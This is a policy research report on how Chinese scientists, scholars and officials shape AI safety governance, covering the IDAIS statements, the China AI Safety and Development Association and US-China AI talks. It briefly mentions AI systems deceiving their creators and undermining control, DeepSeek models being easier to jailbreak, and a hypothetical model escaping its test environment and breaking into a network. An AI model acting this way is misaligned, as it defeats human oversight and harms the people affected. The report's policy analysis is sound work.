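In April 2026, Yao and Zhang joined Bengio in signing a more cautious IDAIS statement in London. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published the full text in Chinese and English. The signatories wrote that open-weight releases are "irreversible", so it is especially important to test the most advanced ones and possibly delay them. They also wanted developers to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from training data, one of the few safeguards that could still work once anyone can download the model.

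This concern remains despite Fu's argument, because finding a flaw does not repair the copies people have already downloaded. Fu and the London signatories disagree mainly about what should happen before the most capable models become public, since the signatories did not ask for an end to open models and Fu did not reject all safeguards.

The experts also disagree about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, but their forecasts are a poor guide to how urgently they want action. At the July 2024 conference where Yao and Zhou urged a rapid shift towards safety, Gao Wen called AGI a distant possibility. Yet he had co-written a 2021 paper arguing that, without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" if an AGI system improved itself repeatedly. Zhang expects truly autonomous AGI to take another 15 to 20 years, but he also signed the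 London statement, which predicts that people with minimal resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

Yao discusses loss of control in terms of human survival, while Zheng focuses on AI that speeds up its own development. Zhou treats it more as an engineering problem. He said that a system able to outperform 99 per cent of experts in many fields should also be able to reflect on and correct itself. Officials can support Zhou's approach without slowing the industry because it calls for more research and better models, and it also favours laboratories like his.

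### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The dialogues let Chinese experts develop proposals with foreign colleagues and then present them at home. The IDAIS website describes the first four meetings, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth.

| Meeting | Main subject | What the signatories proposed |
|---|---|---|
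| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of advanced AI | Coordinated research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | No AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" | Emergency agreements, safety assurances from developers, and research on how to verify them |
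| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception and loss of control | Compulsory safety evaluations, verifiable red lines, and AI that is safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Legal thresholds for testing and delayed release, and stronger defences |

On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines directly to senior Chinese officials and company executives. According to IDAIS, which organised the meeting, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this did not commit them to anything. The chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai) was also among the signatories, and the company joined the international Seoul commitments two months later.

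At the Shanghai meeting, the experts wrote that some AI systems already had the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Earlier statements had mostly described such behaviour as a future risk. The experts asked governments to require developers to test advanced models before release and monitor them afterwards. They also wanted an international body to coordinate standards and check compliance with the red lines.

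The experts again presented their statement to senior Chinese officials. Two of its signatories worked for CAICT. One of them, Wei Kai, became a vice-chair of WG9 the following March and now helps to plan national standards. Zhou attended the meeting, which his laboratory helped host. IDAIS does not list him as a signatory, but two of the laboratory's researchers signed.

### The scholars' draft AI laws

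Two groups of legal scholars have each drafted a comprehensive AI law. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, leads the group behind the AI Model Law. The other group is centred on the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) and published its draft in 2024.

The CASS scholars released the first version of their proposed law in August 2023 and the third in March 2025. The third version kept an earlier proposal to license high-risk uses of AI. It added protection for whistleblowers who report major dangers or falsified safety assessments, and would require companies to set up internal channels for such reports. But the scholars also wanted to make development easier, so they proposed letting developers train open-source models on copyrighted online material unless its creators opted out.

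The CASS group gave extreme risks more prominence in its 2026 outline of a fourth version. It proposed that developers of foundation models (large models on which others build products) monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" throughout a model's life. They would also have to take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or by failures that spread from one system to another. The outline separately extends these duties to AI agents.

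In an article on research priorities published at about the same time, the CUPL group argued that AI risks were changing from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme", and called for safety standards, emergency procedures and clear accountability for extreme harm. The groups now share some experts, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. The government has not adopted either proposal, and the CASS group has published only an outline of its fourth version.

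Some of the scholars' ideas resemble later rules. The third CASS draft called for ethics reviews in public bodies and encouraged outside reviewers for smaller companies, and the ethics rules of April 2026 contain similar provisions. The similarity is weak evidence of influence because China had already introduced ethics reviews for science and technology more generally in 2023.

### The Third Plenum decision of July 2024

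The Third Plenum is a meeting at which party leaders set economic and social policy for about five years. In July 2024 they called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appears alongside food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief. Another section deals with AI-generated content, so Sheehan concludes that the leaders meant large threats to public safety, not censorship. An analyst interviewed by China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, said it was the first direct reference to AI safety in this sense in such a high-level document.

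The timing fits the idea that experts helped put the subject on the agenda. Scientists had been raising extreme risks publicly since about 2020, and in March 2024 they presented their red lines to officials in Beijing. Yao and Zhou gave their warnings at the World AI Conference only weeks before the plenum. But the party spends months drafting such a decision, so the March meeting is a more likely influence than the July speeches.

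Party officials later explained the clause in different ways. The official guide to the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, but not AI escaping human control. A senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, that China needed "frontier safety technology" and controllable general-purpose models. Experts may therefore have helped get AI safety into the decision without persuading the leadership to share their view of the main danger.

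### The Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Concordia AI considered this one of the most specific discussions of AI safety in a high-level Chinese document until then.

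Specialists disagreed about what had influenced Xi's words. In DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argued that safety experts were gaining influence. He noted that Xi had called AI a "global public good", a term Singer traced to statements such as the Venice one. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argued similarly, comparing Xi's call for risk warnings with documents that the China AI Safety and Development Association had distributed in Paris that February. Those documents proposed "early warning thresholds" for catastrophic systems.

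Both comparisons are weaker than they appear. The Venice signatories had called AI safety a public good, meaning that countries should share the work of preventing disasters. Xi may have taken the phrase from the scientists, but he used it for AI itself, and Concordia AI's summary connects it with helping poorer countries get access to the technology.

The language about warnings may have other sources. The Third Plenum decision had already called for monitoring, early warning and risk control in biosafety. In the DigiChina forum, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that the 2021 ethical guidelines and China's revised national emergency plan contained similar mechanisms. The Politburo may simply have applied its usual emergency-management approach to AI.

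Other contributors to the forum saw little change. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how closely the message matched earlier party statements, and noted that the official account did not mention large language models or AGI. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, emphasised the practical use of AI in the economy, and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society emphasised American technology controls and the need for Chinese chips.

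Zheng's later warning about self-improving AI makes it plausible that he raised loss of control with the Politburo, but the official account does not report what he said in his lecture. He may also have become more interested in the subject because the leadership had asked him to speak. Toner and Concordia AI both saw the choice of Zheng, a computer vision expert, as a sign that the session was about AI broadly, not just the most advanced models.

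Influence can also run from leaders to experts. In their 2026 outline, the CASS scholars called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in terms very close to Xi's. Chinese scholars have good reason to use the leadership's language because it makes their proposals easier for officials to accept. Similar wording is therefore useful evidence of experts' influence only when the experts clearly used it first.

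### Other explanations for the leadership's interest

Economic priorities explain much of the timing of Chinese AI policy. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that the leadership has moved between control and growth as its view of the economy and China's technological position has changed. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, for instance, leaders were more confident in Chinese models and may have become more willing to discuss their risks. But they also wanted companies to use the models quickly.

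Safety advocates have to compete with experts who give the opposite advice. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes advisers who think AI will drive growth and could solve many of China's economic problems. Party advisers also often repeat an old slogan that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The leadership's own worries about AI may differ from those of Yao or Zheng. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan finds that fear of unemployment has risen sharply and already appears in policy documents.

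The security services have their own concerns about AI, which they could have formed without scientists' help. Ten days before the Politburo session, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published a long essay on national security in the party's main theoretical journal. AI was the only technology he named in his discussion of technological change. He warned that it could alter the balance of power between countries, and that advanced nations were trying to hold back their rivals.

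The Ministry of State Security also reacted quickly to the spread of OpenClaw in early 2026. It published the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that the agent could spread misinformation. The manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. Millions of people had heard of OpenClaw, and officials responded to it much faster than they have ever acted on a scientific consensus statement.

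Another explanation is that Chinese officials have often worried that other countries will write international AI rules without them. Signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 gave China a place in the discussion without placing any new requirements on it.

Foreigners have also warned the leadership directly. Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, raised catastrophic AI risks with Xi in July 2023, according to The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024). Two years later, Geoffrey Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. Such meetings make it harder to isolate the influence of Chinese experts, although those experts often help arrange them. Hinton's visit, for example, coincided with the Shanghai dialogue that Yao had helped convene.

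New models can also change leaders' minds. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reported that AI safety was suddenly back on the US-China agenda in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos changed expectations of what advanced models could do. That July, Xi made his first known explicit reference to loss of control over AI, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Chinese scientists had warned about loss of control for years, but by then officials had also seen what the new models could do.

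### Which proposals have reached the rules

The newsletter Geopolitechs argued in September 2025 that scholars were debating AI governance intensely while the government had become more cautious, and that many academic discussions seemed to have little effect on policy. The best test of this claim is to compare what the experts asked for with what the state has done.

| Proposal | Who made it | Nearest official action |
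|---|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control | Science ministry committee chaired by Xue, 2021 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and guidelines on agents in 2026 |
| Set red lines for self-replication and deception | IDAIS in Beijing, 2024 | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses such risks, but is voluntary |
| Require safety evaluations for advanced models | IDAIS in Shanghai, 2025 | CAC's compulsory review mainly covers content, and CAICT's wider benchmark is voluntary |
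| Require developers to manage extreme risks | CASS scholars, 2026 | No comprehensive AI law |

The principle of human control is the strongest evidence of expert influence. The 2021 committee used almost the same words that Xi adopted two years later, and did so before ChatGPT, the Bletchley summit or the first IDAIS meeting. That timing rules out several other explanations for where the phrase came from. The 2026 guidelines then gave the principle some practical content, with a provision that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

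The principle of human control over machines was also easy to accept. A party that wants control over companies and information has little reason to object to it, and it does not require any developer to stop. A compulsory test for self-replication would be harder to accept, because a Chinese company could fail it and fall months behind an American competitor.

So far, the sceptics therefore have the stronger argument on binding rules. But Geopolitechs made its assessment before CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark and TC260 set up WG9. The principle of human control also took two years to move from a ministry committee to Xi, and nearly three more to reach the guidelines on agents. At that pace, proposals from 2024 and 2025 could still become rules.

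The experts' connections may also explain the slow progress. Xue and Zeng have advised the science ministry, CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, and the official who praised Zhou's law works for the economic planning body. CAC, which decides whether a chatbot can reach the public, has been less visible in this network. Zhou's position at WG9 now gives him a formal role in a committee that CAC guides, and a better chance than the other six of turning a scientific warning into a test that companies must pass.

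## How was the China AI Safety and Development Association formed, and what has it done?

Eight Chinese institutions launched the association in Paris on 11 February 2025, fifteen months after Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. In those months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai had competed to become China's institute, but none won the role alone. In July 2025 the association ran a public session at the World AI Conference (WAIC), where its members reissued a set of company commitments. Its latest known activity is a closed-door meeting at the 2026 WAIC on 18 July.

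### The opening that foreign institutes created

China sent a group of academics, led by a vice minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Singer and colleagues think the British and American AI safety institutes announced there gave leading Chinese experts a reason to want a Chinese one, which would offer a formal way to work with foreign counterparts.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of countries agreed to build an international network of AI safety institutes. China attended the summit but did not join them. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Individual Chinese experts went to some of the network's meetings.

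DigiChina reported three explanations that observers discussed in private. Chinese ministries may have been slow to agree on an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared being embarrassed if they created an institute and were then not invited. DigiChina could not say which was right, but thought the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason.

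Chinese and Western experts publicly discussed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute in June 2024, during a panel on AI safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) conference. Several of the Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about the idea in response to comments by fellow panellist Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute.

A month later, the party's Third Plenum called for oversight systems for AI safety. Many observers took this as a hint that an institute was coming, according to AI Frontiers. The association that followed does not supervise anyone.

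### Rival bids in Beijing and Shanghai

In the second half of 2024, Chinese experts and institutions debated what form an AI safety institute should take and who should lead it. Several groups put themselves forward, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute.

Among the candidates, BAAI was closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey by the think tank IAPS. Shanghai AI Laboratory had done more on testing. It wanted to do more abroad but had done little international work so far.

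Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was the most visible contender. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance opened with Zeng as its director. It works like a safety institute for the city and appears to test Chinese models. A similarly named group had started in Shanghai in July.

Zeng also gave a speech at the United Nations that September, five months before the association's launch. One of his slides showed a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough equivalent of a safety institute. That name is a literal translation of the association's Chinese name. Either Zeng already knew what other experts were planning or they later adopted the name he used.

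A website with the same Chinese name was also online by September 2024, but it did not identify any people or organisations. In late October and early November, several AI policy experts in Beijing still said China had not announced its AI safety institute. The website is therefore poor evidence that the association existed before 2025.

Zeng became one of the association's listed experts, and his employer, the academy's Institute of Automation, became a member. His Beijing institute and the Shanghai group had not joined by July 2026, when the association listed the same eight members as in February 2025.

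The Beijing institute continued its own work, and in March 2026 it was working on frontier AI safety with the World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing. The conference planned to turn the research into a series of annual reports and to release the first findings at its 2026 summit in Wuzhen.

Singer and colleagues argue that a network allowed the government to avoid choosing one institution over the others. Geopolitechs, whose author attended several events in Paris, wrote that Chinese research institutions had no common leader on AI safety, and that the government had either not settled on an approach or preferred to leave things as they were. These explanations are compatible, since an undecided government has good reason to keep several institutions involved. The French and Indian networks, announced in January 2025, had also made this structure less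 unusual.

### The launch in Paris

The association held its launch as an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute organised the launch. More than 60 experts took part, over 150 people registered to attend, and the online audience exceeded 140,000, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

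Xue Lan chaired the event and told the audience that the association was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and would represent the Chinese side in talks with institutes abroad. He presented it as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had announced in 2023.

Although the event launched a safety body, much of it was about the uses of AI. Its theme was "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application". Hu Guodong, who directs an AI laboratory at the industry ministry (MIIT), described how AI was helping Chinese farms, businesses and hospitals. Wei Liang, a vice president of CAICT, spoke about industrial innovation as well as the safety benchmark and company commitments.

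The foreign speakers were more direct about extreme risks. Tegmark wanted powerful AI systems to meet safety standards before release, as medicines and nuclear plants do. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued that preventing loss of control required coordination among the countries with the most advanced technology. He thought a global network of safety institutes would be essential for this.

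Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, promoted the association at another side event and in a newspaper article the next day. She wrote that it was "established with government support" but did not say which department had supported it.

### Members and leaders

The members are two universities, four research institutes or laboratories, and two institutes under MIIT. The table lists what each is publicly known to have done in the association.

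| Member | Type of institution | Known part in the association |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Provides the address and telephone number; Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Xu Wei have spoken at events |
| Peking University | University | Sent experts to the Paris launch |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research institute | Employs Zeng Yi, one of the listed experts |
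| BAAI | State-backed laboratory | Took part in the Paris launch |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Zhou Bowen is a listed expert; the laboratory helped to present the company commitments |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | Helped to organise the Paris launch |
| CAICT | Institute under MIIT | Led work on the company commitments; Wei Kai is a listed expert |
| CCID | Institute under MIIT | Its head, Zhang Li, spoke at the July 2025 session |

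The association had not announced a director when DigiChina examined its website in February 2025. The site listed ten "experts" without explaining their roles. In October 2025, AI Frontiers described Yao, Xue, Xu, Zhou, Wei Kai and Zeng as leaders of the association and Fu as its main spokesperson. The website did not mention Fu when Singer and colleagues looked at it earlier that year.

Four of these seven people (Fu, Yao, Xue and Xu) work at Tsinghua, which gives the university a strong position in a network whose members are formally equal. Zhou and Wei Kai hold their WG9 posts through TC260, not through the association.

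The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) is the member that most surprised Singer and colleagues. It does research for the government and coordinates industry bodies, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Part of it works with the military industry, offering testing and helping to develop products from military-civilian innovation. It had taken part in unofficial international talks on the digital economy but played only a small role in AI policy abroad.

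Singer and colleagues suggest that the association may include CCID either for administrative support, which CCID provides to industry bodies, or to speak for AI development alongside members that concentrate on safety. The public evidence fits the second explanation slightly better, because Zhang Li has appeared as a speaker, while Tsinghua provides the contact details and has helped to organise events. However, CCID could do a lot of administrative work without outsiders noticing.

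### What the name suggests

The association's Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, or "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The official English name puts safety before development, replaces "network" with "association" and leaves out "research".

Singer and colleagues think the different word order may be deliberate, with safety first for a foreign audience that wants to talk about AI risk and development first at home, where economic growth has priority. This is plausible, but the organisers' English account of the Paris launch uses both orders, with "Development and Safety" in the headline and "Safety and Development" in the last paragraph. The organisers would probably have been more consistent if they had carefully chosen the order to send a message.

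The choice between "association" and "network" was also unsettled at first. Fu's article used "Network", which is closer to the Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that "association" may help avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China had not joined.

### The founding document's six proposals

At the Paris event, the association shared a document on international cooperation in AI safety and "inclusive development". It makes six proposals:

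1. Build a global system for governing AI safety, with the United Nations as the main place for consultation. National safety institutes would discuss common risks and share good practice. Countries should know about the most advanced AI systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating.
2. Work together against the misuse of AI, including disinformation and its use by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.
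3. Develop a scientific consensus on severe risks and red lines, set up early warnings for systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence, and invest more in safety research.
4. Share information about safety standards, regulation and technology among researchers, companies and governments, and encourage standards organisations to cooperate.
5. Create international research networks and a group of experts to identify and assess AI risks worldwide, and exchange research and technical tools.
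6. Help developing countries to govern AI, for example by building infrastructure and platforms for safety testing.

The third proposal is more demanding in English, because it includes "early warning thresholds" where the Chinese version mentions only early warning. Governments or scientists would have to agree on a threshold in advance, but could decide case by case when to issue a warning. The fifth proposal, however, is more specific in Chinese, because it gives the expert group a role in testing. The differences therefore look more like loose translation than a consistent attempt to promise more to foreigners.

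The first proposal is hard to reconcile with China's support for open models, because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. The document does not explain how governments would identify a dangerous model in time.

Most of the proposals are requests to governments and other organisations. They do not give the association's members specific tasks, a budget or a timetable.

### The July 2025 session in Shanghai

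The association's first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour session on AI development and safety at WAIC on 26 July 2025. It was one of the conference's two plenaries, which rank just below the opening forum in prominence. According to Concordia AI, no main forum or plenary at the conference had previously focused explicitly on safety. The number of forums on AI safety and governance rose only from 15 in 2024 to 16 in 2025, so the main change was the subject's greater prominence in the programme.

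The association attracted speakers including four Turing Award winners: Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, also gave his warning about AI and weapons of mass destruction at this session. Other discussions covered technical verification methods and the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. AI Frontiers wrote that many in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time.

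Wu Wei, Shanghai's executive vice mayor, also spoke, calling for a global consensus on AI safety. Another speaker, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". Fu and the organisers of the Paris event had already claimed this, but Concordia AI considers Huo's statement the first public confirmation by an official. His statement also fits the theory that the NDRC was the association's main supporter in government, although he did not say so.

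### The reissued company commitments

At the same session, Yu and representatives of Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID presented the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, a revised version of the December 2024 commitments. The association's members issued the new text in their own name, but CAICT led the work, according to CAICT's announcement, which the security news site Secrss reposted.

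The first five commitments stayed the same. The changes were in the sixth and a new seventh:

| Commitment | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frontier safety | Research risks in new areas such as agents and robots, and build AI that helps with social problems | Keeps the general promise of research and socially useful AI, drops the mention of agents and robots, and adds a promise to assess and prevent misuse in high-risk situations |
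| 7. International cooperation | None | Join international discussions, share methods for managing risks, and help the public learn about and use AI |

The new sixth commitment is slightly stronger because companies promise to prevent risks as well as study them. But it is also vaguer, because it does not define a high-risk situation. The only danger it describes is misuse. It does not mention loss of control, although the association had called for red lines and warnings about existential risks five months earlier. The members apparently found it easier to propose such measures internationally than to include them in a text for Chinese companies.

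In the association's Chinese introduction, the members describe self-regulation as essential for winning the trust of society, but in the English version they refer to the trust of "the international community". This difference is better evidence than the association's name that the members adjust their message for foreign readers, since a translator is unlikely to confuse society with the international community.

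DeepSeek was absent from this second round, so the association could not present China's best-known AI developer as an active supporter of the new text. No public explanation for its absence is known.

### Activity in 2026

The association was much less visible at the next global AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. China sent a smaller delegation than it had to Paris and made fewer announcements, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. IAPS suggests this may have been partly because the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year holiday.

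Tsinghua experts still took part, but under their own institute's name. Liang Zheng advised one of the summit's working groups, and his colleague Wang Jingyu attended an official side event on frontier AI safety. The Institute for AI International Governance's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026) describes their work without mentioning the association. The institute had helped organise the Paris launch, so it would probably have mentioned any major event the association held in New Delhi.

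The association's website was still online on 1 April 2026, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, consulted it for *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The last known check of the association's resources was in October 2025, when AI Frontiers still found no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website.

In July 2026 the association returned to WAIC to hold a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies and members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. Three Tsinghua institutes and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies co-hosted the meeting, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue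 on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

The programme was more technical than the one in Paris. Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of advanced models. He divided the risks into misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion". Xu Wei also spoke about safety benchmarks, and Xue Lan discussed how to assess countries' AI capabilities.

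Xu Jia, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a "maturity model" for AI safety, which grades how well developed an organisation's safety practices are. The model closely matches a priority TC260 had announced in April, so the meeting may have given foreign experts an early look at ideas that could enter a Chinese standard. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what role safety institutes should play.

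The speakers presented work by Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory. After the meeting, the association promised to "continue to advance research" on evaluating frontier AI, promote safety standards and represent China in exchanges with foreign institutes. It did not announce a research team or a test of its own.

In September 2025, Geopolitechs predicted that a new international organisation proposed by China would replace the association as the country's main body for AI safety governance. That organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), was established in Shanghai in the same month as the association's closed-door meeting. At the time, the association still described itself as China's representative to foreign safety institutes.

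## Who speaks for China on AI safety abroad?

Who speaks for China on AI safety depends on the setting. Vice-Premier He Lifeng leads the AI talks with the United States, diplomats speak at the United Nations, and senior scientists attend unofficial dialogues. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement that created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The China AI Safety and Development Association introduced itself in Paris as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but China is not known to have joined those institutes' network.

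| Setting | Who represents China | Known part of the association or its members |
|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes | No member; individual experts have attended some meetings | The association offers itself as the institutes' Chinese counterpart |
| UN negotiations | Diplomats and other officials | None |
| UN scientific panel | Song Haitao and Wang Jian, in a personal capacity | Neither comes from a member institution |
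| Talks with the United States | He Lifeng | None |
| Unofficial dialogues | Scientists, policy scholars and former officials | Experts from Tsinghua, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory take part |
| WAICO | Wang Yi signed for the government | None |

### The network of AI safety institutes

The network first met in November 2024, without China. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its most practical work is joint testing: several institutes run the same tests on the same model and try to explain any differences in the results. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and learned that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, so the network has been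 developing Chinese-language tests without a mainland Chinese institute.

Caution about letting China into the network is reasonable, because a detailed test for biological weapons knowledge is itself sensitive, and a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass them. But people worldwide use Chinese open models, and the network's members would learn more about them from the laboratories that know them best. The members could share general methods, such as how to give an agent tools or how to count a failed attempt, without sharing the dangerous questions.

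Foreign institutes can also test open Chinese models without anyone's permission. In September 2025, the American centre tested DeepSeek's models and reported that they were easier to hijack and jailbreak than the American models it used for comparison. The centre needs a developer's help only to test models with secret weights or to learn about a model before its release.

Members of the network can cooperate with China before it joins. Singapore, a member, has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on testing. Britain's contacts are looser. It invited China to Bletchley in 2023, and members of a British delegation attended the association's closed-door meeting in July 2026, but neither contact was a joint test.

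### The United Nations

China prefers to discuss global AI rules at the United Nations. On 28 September 2026 a journalist asked the foreign ministry whether the dialogue with Washington would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

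The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to AI. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), there were more than 1,500 written submissions, in which most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building up poorer countries' ability to use AI. China's offer to developing countries therefore matches most governments' requests more closely than a proposal about loss of control would.

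The UN also has a scientific panel of 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. The panel summarises evidence about AI's risks and benefits but does not recommend policy. No country may have more than two members. The two from China are Song Haitao, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (a different body from Shanghai AI Laboratory), and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. They serve as individuals and do not represent the Chinese government.

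Neither man is among the scientists best known for warning about frontier risks. Zeng Yi, one of the association's listed experts, was a member of the UN's previous AI advisory body, which finished its work in 2024. People linked to the association have therefore lost a direct way to contribute to the UN's expert work, though the panel can still cite their research.

### The talks with the United States

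American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with a Chinese foreign ministry official as co-chair. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. No second round of talks took place after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

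Trump and Xi agreed to start again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would work out a protocol to keep the most capable models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. According to Fudan University's analysis, this gave the two governments a common threat to discuss instead of each other's conduct. The focus on non-state actors also suits Chinese officials' interests. Graylin, who attended WAIC in July, judged that proposals about cyber, biological and chemical misuse had a better chance in China than proposals about loss of control.

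Bessent and He Lifeng held the first session in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the subject in a single sentence at the end. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

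The U.S. and Chinese statements were nearly identical. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the administration's new name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese statement kept the term AI and said "in November 2026". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

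It is unconfirmed whether the November session took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in an interview, covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That report does not mention a separate session of the dialogue or an exchange on testing. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests the leaders remained far apart on wider rules.

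The military agreement fits one part of the agenda Bessent had announced, keeping human judgement in command, but does not address the other, testing models before release. A promise to keep a person involved in launching an attack does not stop a criminal from using a model to write malware. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Which ministry leads, and who would answer the phone

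The Commerce Ministry appears to lead on the Chinese side. After the New York session, its spokesperson said China would discuss the follow-up through the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. On 8 October, a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department without naming it, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

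This is a marked change from 2024, when the foreign ministry took the lead. The advantage of the new arrangement is that He Lifeng, as a vice-premier, can give instructions to several ministries. The disadvantage is that AI safety is now discussed alongside tariffs and chips, so a trade dispute that interrupts the consultations could also interrupt the work on AI.

Technical staff matter more to the incident channel than a vice-premier does. If a model in a Chinese laboratory escaped from its test environment and broke into an American company's network, American officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack by the Chinese state. To prevent that, the laboratory would have to notice the escape and tell its government quickly, an official would have to judge it serious enough to report to Washington, and someone there would have to believe the message.

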